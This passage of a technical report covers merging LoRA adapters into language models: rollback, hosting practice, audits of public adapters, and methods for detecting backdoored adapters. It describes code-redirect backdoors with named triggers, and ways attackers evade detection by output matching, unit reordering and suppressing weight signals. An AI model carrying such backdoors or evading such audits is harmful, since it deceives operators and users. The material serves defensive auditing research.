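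The shipped files then have the damaged matrix in common, so finding it is of little use. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Spectral DeTuning's error stayed high however many adapters the attacker collected. Ordinary fine-tuning worked better as an attack. Fine-tuning the damaged model on 100,000 examples raised its score for how well images matched their captions from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original model. That recovered about three quarters of the lost score, though Ahn and colleagues call the result far below the original. They claim practical resistance, not cryptographic security. Their defence also depends on secure hardware, so it can't protect an ordinary merged model that anyone may download and run.

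### Storing adapters in a form that allows rebuilding

Alipour and Amiri design the merge to be reversible from the start. Their method, Reversible Model Merging, replaces a set of adapters with a smaller shared set of vectors and some coefficients, then uses these to rebuild each adapter when needed.

The method works through the thin matrices one position at a time. At a given position, each of n adapters has a vector xᵢ of r numbers. Instead of all n vectors, the method stores their average μ, a few basis vectors w₁ to w_p, and p coefficients for each adapter. The rebuilt vector is

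x̂ᵢ = μ + cᵢ₁w₁ + … + cᵢₚwₚ

This takes p(r + n) + r numbers instead of rn. For eight rank-16 adapters and three basis vectors, that is 88 numbers instead of 128, or 69% as many. The decomposition gives the basis with the smallest total error, but some error remains unless the vectors fit into p directions. The base model must also be available, because the method rebuilds only the adapters.

The table shows results for eight rank-16 RoBERTa adapters. SST-2 tests whether the model distinguishes positive from negative reviews, and CoLA tests whether it recognises grammatical sentences.

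| Stored form | Storage | Average of eight tasks | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 100% | 77.7 | 94.5 | 53.9 |
| Rebuilt from three basis vectors | 69% | 58.6 | 93.1 | 6.6 |
| Rebuilt from two basis vectors | 50% | 51.4 | 90.7 | 0.0 |
| One combination (TIES) | 13% | 41.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |

Calling the merge "reversible" overstates the result. Some of the eight adapters came back almost intact but others were useless, and the average doesn't show this difference. If one of the eight had been a safety adapter, the method would not have prioritized recovering it.

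The comparison with TIES also unfairly favors the new method. Alipour and Amiri combined the A matrices and the B matrices separately, which creates untrained cross products. They rejected adding the full updates because the sum takes up as much space as a weight matrix. But anyone who merges the sum into the base stores a matrix of that size anyway.

The method saves little storage for a typical operator. Eight rank-16 adapters for a model with 8 billion weights take up about 640 MB, and using three basis vectors would save roughly 200 MB, while the base model itself takes up 16 GB. The method becomes more attractive with hundreds of adapters, because the storage it needs falls towards p/r of the original, or 19% in this case. For a handful of adapters, keeping the adapter files is easier and gives exact results.

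### Rolling back a fault

Suppose a merged customer-service model starts giving dangerous medical advice. If the operator has kept the base model, they can reload it. If they have kept only the adapter, subtracting it from the merged weights should restore a 16-bit base almost perfectly. An operator who has kept neither, and can't download the base, can't return to a model with known test results. Further training might suppress the bad advice, but it would produce a new model that needs its own testing.

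Removing one adapter from a mixture is harder. Subtracting Δ₁ from W + Δ₁ + Δ₂ leaves W + Δ₂, apart from rounding, and the operator may never have tested that model. TIES alters each adapter's update before adding it to the sum, so the operator would have to subtract the altered update instead of the one in the adapter's file.

If a developer merges one adapter and then trains a second on the result, the second is fitted to weights that include the first. Removing the first, even with exact subtraction, leaves the second on weights it was not trained on, and the model may not behave as intended. A partial rollback therefore needs the same safety tests as a new merge.

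## Deployed services and public collections: swapping, checking and record-keeping

An operator who keeps the base model and the adapter file can always undo a merge. A hosting company can make this easy by merging the adapter each time a server starts and leaving both files unchanged. In public collections, many adapters don't fit the model a user wants to use, and anyone can upload one with hidden behaviour.

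### What hosting companies offer

Fireworks recommends merging for customers who serve a single adapted model. With its "live merge" option, the server loads the base model and the adapter when a deployment starts, adds the adapter's update to the base weights, and serves the result as an ordinary model. Fireworks recommends keeping adapters separate for customers who serve several variants of one base model. The customer deploys the base model once, loads the adapters onto it, and names one of them in each request. According to Fireworks, the number of loaded adapters has little effect on speed, but the overhead grows with the number of simultaneous requests.

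Number formats restrict this choice. Fireworks doesn't allow separate adapters on its FP8 and FP4 configurations, which are the default for many of its base models. Customers using those models have to pick a BF16 configuration or merge the adapter. This is a product decision, not a technical necessity, since Tran and Yu ran separate adapters on FP8 and NVFP4 models in vLLM.

To serve a merged model in FP8, Fireworks keeps BF16 copies of the base and the adapter, adds them in BF16, and quantizes the sum as the server starts. It tells customers who build their own merged files to work in the same order and to use the original release's quantization scheme, because another scheme can silently lower quality. Merging before quantizing avoids the heavy losses of merging into an already quantized model, but customers can't do this if the developer released the base only in 4 bits.

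Amazon's SageMaker documentation describes a training setting, `merge_weights`, that merges the adapter into the base model after training. Amazon suggests turning it on for deployment without adapter overhead. If it is off, the customer receives only the adapter, which they must load together with its base model but can swap for another at inference time.

Merging for speed need not end modularity. After a live merge, the customer can still download the adapter, and Fireworks needs no stored copy of the merged model. To replace a faulty adapter, the operator starts a new deployment from the same base and a different adapter file. This is slower than naming another adapter in the next request, and every merged deployment needs its own copy of the weights in memory, but no information is lost. Information is lost when people save the merged model, delete the adapter and pass on only the merged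 file.

Kliukovkin found that the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang document ways to load and unload adapters while running, whereas KServe loads them only at startup. Research on such servers has focused on speed. None of the 62 systems in Kliukovkin's review addresses whether to admit an untrusted adapter, and Kliukovkin describes rollback to an earlier version of an adapter as barely studied.

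### Which adapters people download

Kliukovkin's census gives an idea of the adapters operators might be admitting. On 24 November 2026, Hugging Face's public collection listed 8,530 repositories tagged as adapters of the seven chosen base models, and 7,051 of them had a readable LoRA configuration. The median rank was 16, and 93% of the adapters had a rank of 8, 16, 32 or 64.

Over the previous 30 days, 1% of the adapters received 30% of the downloads, and 10% received 51%. Checking about 70 adapters would therefore cover almost a third of the downloads, and checking about 700 would cover half. The other half is spread over more than 6,300 adapters that few people are likely to examine closely.

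These figures are rough because repository owners set the tags themselves, ten authors account for 32% of the sample, and Kliukovkin did not remove duplicates or successive snapshots of the same training run. Download counts also don't measure use, since a company may download an adapter once and use it to answer millions of requests.

Public records of requests can't fill this gap for language models, because none that Kliukovkin found identifies the adapter. Alibaba's image-service data shows how many adapters each request used but not which ones. A record of its language-model platform, also from 2026, shows whether each server ran a base model, a fine-tuned one or both. If a popular adapter turned out to be dangerous, nobody outside the hosting companies could estimate how many answers it had produced.

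### Two checks before a merge

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon and colleagues propose two checks for a public adapter. Its configuration file must name the exact base model the user intends to merge into, and the norm of the adapter's update, taken over all layers, must exceed 1.0.

Two adapters listed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed. One, supposedly specialized for code, had an update with a norm of 0.02 and no measurable effect. The other's public page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file specified Llama 3. That adapter's update had a norm of 46, compared with 1.07 to 16.6 for the four adapters that passed.

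In the earlier test of combined adapters, merging the four sound ones lowered the GSM8K score by 10.5 points and the HumanEval score by 18.3. The table comes from a later rerun, in which those losses were slightly smaller. It shows what happened when Aharon and colleagues added each failed adapter to the four.

| Merged into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.7 | 62.8 |
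| Four adapters that passed | 61.5 | 47.6 |
| The four and the near-empty one | 61.2 | 47.6 |
| The four and the one for Llama 3 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| The four and both failures | 36.7 | 42.7 |

The base check did the important work here, since the near-empty adapter was harmless.

The norm check needs more care than Aharon and colleagues suggest. They report that any threshold from 0.1 to 1.5 gives the same decisions, but one of their four accepted adapters would fail at 1.1. A fixed threshold can also reject an adapter that its makers kept small on purpose. Abacus.AI's correction for a coding agent had a norm of 0.123 before merging, so it would have failed this check.

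To see how common such problems are, Aharon and colleagues sampled 80 adapters from search results, half for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and half for version 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and only six passed. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 had an update close to zero. The figure measures how often someone would go wrong by searching for a model's name and merging whatever came up. It doesn't show that most public adapters are defective, since nearly all the Mistral adapters named version 0.1 or 0.2 and may work well with those versions.

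A brief test run does not replace reading the configuration. Aharon and colleagues compared the model's next-token predictions with and without each adapter on ten short prompts. The near-empty adapter stood out because it never changed the most likely token. The Llama 3 adapter left that token unchanged on 80% of the prompts, the same share as the accepted code adapter. The damage from the Llama 3 adapter appeared only in the full mathematics and programming tests.

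A configuration file can still be wrong or falsified. Aharon and colleagues therefore also published hashes, short fingerprints that change if any byte of a file changes. They hashed each adapter file and the base model's configuration and first three weight files. An auditor should hash all the weight files, since a change in any later one would otherwise go unnoticed. Two people can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same base, but they can't tell from hashes which base an adapter was trained on unless its maker recorded that at the time.

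### Examining a separate adapter

A separate adapter helps an auditor narrow down the source of a fault. If the base files match the developer's hashes, any change in the weights must be in the adapter. The auditor can run the same prompts with the adapter on and off, and attribute any difference beyond numerical noise to the adapter. The configuration lists the rank and the adapted layers, and the repository page shows who uploaded the file and what else they have published.

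A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. It is the hardest fault to find by switching the adapter on and off, because a test prompt must include the trigger to reveal it. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tried to find backdoors without running the model. They reasoned that a simple rule linking a trigger to a response would concentrate the update in few directions. For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, they computed five statistics, including the update's norm and the share of its strength in its largest rank-1 component. A simple classifier then combined these 20 numbers into a score.

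One classifier was trained for each of three small models, on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. None of the classifiers made a mistake on 50 further adapters of each kind.

This is an easier test than screening a public collection. The backdoored test adapters used the same two triggers as the training ones, "cf" and "Important update:", and the attackers didn't try to evade the classifier. The classifier raised no false alarms on fifty harmless adapters, but with a sample that small, its actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 400 of Kliukovkin's 7,051 adapters. The method could still help decide which adapters to examine first.

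### Reading the difference between a model and its base

Several groups have tried to find hidden behaviour by subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned model's weights. This also works on a merged model if the auditor has the base weights.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, November 2026) tested whether a language model could review weight changes for backdoors. The backdoored models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, and wrote code that sent web requests to a different host whenever the prompt contained a trigger. A script produced a one-page list of the vocabulary tokens that the weight change affected most. The reviewing model read this list and a few sentences on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, then judged whether it had done anything else relevant to security.

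For comparison, the same reviewer read a page listing the tokens that the fine-tuned model had become more likely to produce, based on running both models on six ordinary tasks.

| Fine-tuned models | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers trained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, all layers trained | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
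| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The weight summary failed completely on Bulut's adapters, but this result may not apply to most public ones. Bulut's adapters changed only attention matrices, so the half of the summary page that covers a different part of the last layer was empty. In Kliukovkin's census, three quarters of adapters changed all seven main matrices.

The perfect scores of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues are also compatible with this result, because they came from a different task. Their classifier was given a hundred backdoored adapters made with the same triggers and only had to sort new adapters into two groups. Bulut's reviewer had no backdoored examples and had to work out what had changed. Bulut's task is closer to what a company faces when a supplier delivers an adapter, and the output comparison, which takes little compute, did much better on it.

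The brief mattered as much as the page. When the brief described the redirect as intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models. A company moving its code to a new domain might want this change, and the weights can't show whether anyone asked for it. The reviewer also never found a backdoor that changed a single character of the host name.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares methods on five kinds of backdoor in a model with 4 billion weights. The best method finds the main directions of the weight change in each layer and translates them into vocabulary tokens, accounting for how later layers would process them. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten tokens. But the scoring assumed that the word was already known, while a real auditor would have to recognise it in a list.

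An attacker can defeat each type of comparison. Methods that compare outputs or internal activations on ordinary text fail if the attacker trains the model to match its base whenever the trigger is absent. Comparing weights still works in that case, but it fails if the attacker reorders the model's hidden units. Reordering leaves the model's function unchanged, but subtracting one model's weights from the other's then compares unrelated numbers. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that resisted both tricks.

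Keeping adapters separate blocks one way of hiding a backdoor from weight comparisons. Someone who supplies a merged model can reorder its units, but a low-rank update cannot rearrange thousands of units in a base whose hash the auditor has checked. Weight comparisons can still miss a backdoor in a separate adapter, because they also missed backdoors when the attacker trained only certain matrices, and an adapter's maker can choose to train only those.

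A backdoor's trigger can sometimes be identified from the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a model's weight change from fine-tuning with those of clean fine-tuned models, and reports that one of the trigger's tokens often ranked first in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. An attacker who knows the method's formula can suppress the signal during training without weakening the backdoor.

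Operators can also monitor a model in use for signs that the update is active. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, took the 20 main directions of change from each of two matrices per layer, recorded how strongly ordinary conversations activated them, and flagged anything outside that range. For four of five backdoors trained with LoRA, the monitor flagged every answer to a prompt with the trigger, and for the fifth it flagged 67%. False alarms stayed below 1%. The fifth backdoor's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the ordinary conversations and probably widened the normal range.

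### What merging takes away from an auditor

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method without a base model, using the main directions of the fine-tuned weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. An auditor with only a merged file can still test the model's behaviour but has no dependable way to isolate what the adapter changed.

| Check | Separate adapter and base | Merged model and base | Merged model alone |
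|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the starting weights | Compare hashes | Compare the base's hashes, then subtract | Not possible |
| Run prompts with and without the update | Switch the adapter off | Run both models | Not possible |
| Inspect the update | Read A and B | Subtract the base | Unreliable |
| Find the adapter's author | Check its repository | Only from records | Only from records |
| Test for harmful answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

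The middle column has one advantage over the first. Subtraction gives the update as it is after rounding, so the auditor doesn't spend time on changes that never reached the deployed weights.

An operator can keep a mixture of adapters removable by storing it as a single adapter. Four rank-16 updates add up to a matrix of rank at most 64, so one rank-64 adapter can hold their sum exactly. If that is too large, the method in *Compress then Merge* fits the mixture into a chosen lower rank, with some loss of accuracy. Either way, the operator can switch off the whole mixture at once, but removing just one of the adapters in it still requires the original files.

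Scale-QLoRA, a method by Li and colleagues for merging adapters into 4-bit models, changes only the block scales. The 4-bit codes, about 90% of the file, stay identical to the base model's, so an auditor can compare those bytes directly and concentrate on the scales. Copies merged for different tasks can also share the codes, which reduced storage for four adapters by a factor of three. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one base model with separate adapters still takes less storage and swaps faster.

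### Where safety tuning should sit

A developer could also keep safety tuning in a separate adapter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* suggests that this is feasible, but no published study appears to have compared separate and merged safety tuning in a running service. Developers therefore have to choose based on reasoning and what is known about how adapters fail.

A separate safety adapter is easier to maintain than a merged one. The developer can correct it by distributing one small file, measure its effect by switching it off, and return to the previous version if the new one refuses too much. Keeping it separate also avoids the rounding that may have weakened the RMCT adapters when Gupta and colleagues merged them.

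A server can run without adapter support, and the operator may not notice. Fireworks approves each server configuration for particular versions of a base model. It warns that if a customer requests separate adapters on a configuration not approved for that exact version, the system drops the request without an error and starts a default configuration that rejects adapters. The customer may then see a loading failure with no obvious cause, or get the base model's answers. The same mistake during training produces an error.

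The harm from a missing adapter depends on what the adapter was for. Losing one that set the writing style makes the answers duller, but the model still refuses harmful requests. If the adapter supplied those refusals, the model stops refusing, and few users will complain because it seems more helpful to them.

The ten-prompt comparison that missed the Llama 3 adapter would probably catch this fault, since a server with no adapter behaves exactly like one with a near-empty adapter. An operator could run it after every deployment and stop the server if the answers match the base model's. It would be less reliable at catching a partial failure, such as the one at Abacus.AI, where the serving engine ignored 80 of 232 adapted matrices.

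A separate safety adapter also has to run alongside other users' adapters. On Fireworks, a request names one adapter, so a customer's adapter would replace the safety adapter. If a server applies both, each pair needs safety testing, because adapters can interfere with each other. According to Kliukovkin, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, lets each request choose an adapter and its strength. Whoever controls that setting could set the safety adapter's strength to zero.

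Merging safety tuning into the base avoids these accidents. Every customer's adapter then starts from weights that already refuse harmful requests, and a misconfigured server falls back to a model that also refuses them. However, each revision creates a new base. Adapters trained on the old version no longer match the new one, so someone has to retest and perhaps retrain them. The Llama 3 adapter shows how much damage a mismatch can do, though a safety revision would probably do less because it would usually change the weights much less than the step from Llama 3 to 3.1.

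Neither merging a safety adapter nor keeping it separate stops a determined person who has the weights. Deleting a separate adapter takes no skill, and *RefusalGuard* reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to break the refusals of models with built-in safety tuning. The choice mostly affects accidents and maintenance.

For most developers, the safer default is to merge established safety tuning into the base model that everyone builds on. An urgent correction can run as a separate adapter until the next version of the base model includes it. Until then, the server should not start without that adapter, and the developer should test it together with the customers' adapters that will run with it.

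### Records that keep a merged model traceable

A merged model usually changes after its maker finishes it. Li and colleagues list steps that may follow, including export by other tools, conversion to another format and requantization when the serving software changes. Each step can alter the weights, and the change may not be apparent from the file's name. A useful record would contain at least the following.

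| Record | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| The base model's exact version, with a hash of every weight file | Reloading or subtracting the right base |
| The adapter file, its hash, its author and the base it was trained on | Rebuilding the model and tracing a fault to its source |
| The strength of each adapter and the method used to combine them | Reversing the merge, since an adapter file doesn't contain later choices |
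| Number formats, and whether merging or quantizing came first | Judging how much of the update may have survived |
| The merging and quantizing software, with versions, settings and any sample data | Repeating the same rounding |
| A short statement of what the adapter should change | Recognising changes that nobody requested |
| Hashes of the model before and after each conversion | Linking every copy to the one before it |
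| Safety results, with the hash of the tested file and the serving software | Checking that the tests cover the model in use |

Naming the 4-bit format isn't enough, because no two of the NVFP4 quantization outputs that Li and colleagues compared agreed bit for bit.

With such a record, an auditor who doesn't trust the supplier can rebuild the model from the base and the adapter. If the hashes match, the supplier added nothing else. A mismatch may be harmless, because another computer can add numbers in a different order and round an occasional weight differently, so the auditor should then check where the two files differ. A few scattered weights that are off by one rounding step are probably harmless, but a change in a layer that the adapter doesn't touch needs an explanation. The auditor should compare the merged weights before quantization, because a method such as GPTQ can spread a tiny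 difference in one weight to many others.
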